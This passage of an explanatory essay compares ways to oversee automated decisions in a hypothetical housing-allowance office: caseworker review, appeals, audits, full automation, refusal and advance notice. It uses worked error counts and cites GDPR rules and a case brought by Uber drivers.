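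A hypothetical month in the office shows how the first three would work. Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 60 wrongly stop a payment and 40 wrongly continue one. If caseworkers with enough time caught 70 of these errors but wrongly overrode nine good recommendations, there would be 39 errors, 30 missed and nine new. Checking all 1,000 files at ten minutes each would take about 167 hours, roughly one extra full-time job.

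Appeals would cost less but correct far fewer errors. If one in five of the 60 people who wrongly lost their payments appealed, and four in five won, about ten would get their money back. Nobody would appeal the other 40 errors. An audit would correct nothing that month, but it might find that early wages had caused 20 of the wrongful stops. The office could then prevent similar ones the following December.

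Audits and appeals work better together. Auditors can use successful appeals to decide where to look, and any resulting change to the software also helps people who would never have appealed. The auditors also need to sample cases that nobody appealed, or they will learn only about mistakes that affect people with the time and confidence to complain.

For some tasks, full automation is better. If the office raises every allowance by 3% in April, a person who retypes the amounts will only add mistakes. When software is almost always right, even a careful overseer can easily introduce more errors than she corrects. Removing the overseer would at least stop the office from blaming her. In the EU, openly automating the decision could also give the cleaner the GDPR's safeguards for solely automated decisions, which she might not have had with a token overseer.

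At the other extreme, refusing to use a system protects people from its errors and from any surveillance it involves. Green points out that refusal doesn't have to mean keeping everything as it was. An office that rejected the software could still average incomes over several months or ask employers for payment dates.

Most of these options also apply to companies, but Green's proposal for public approval was aimed at governments. No council votes on how Uber closes drivers' accounts or how Cigna refuses claims. People affected by company decisions like these depend more on regulators, courts and appeals, which can be slow. The Uber drivers who won their case in Amsterdam in April 2023 were still waiting for some of their information that October.

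For the cleaner, the timing of an appeal matters as much as the right to one. The office could write to her before stopping her allowance, tell her which two figures differ, and keep paying while she replies. If it did this for 100 people a month and 90 of them turned out not to be entitled, it would pay 90 allowances for a month too long, though it might recover some of them, and the other ten tenants would keep their rent money. A council could reasonably decide in public whether that is worth it, provided that it hears from tenants as well as taxpayers.
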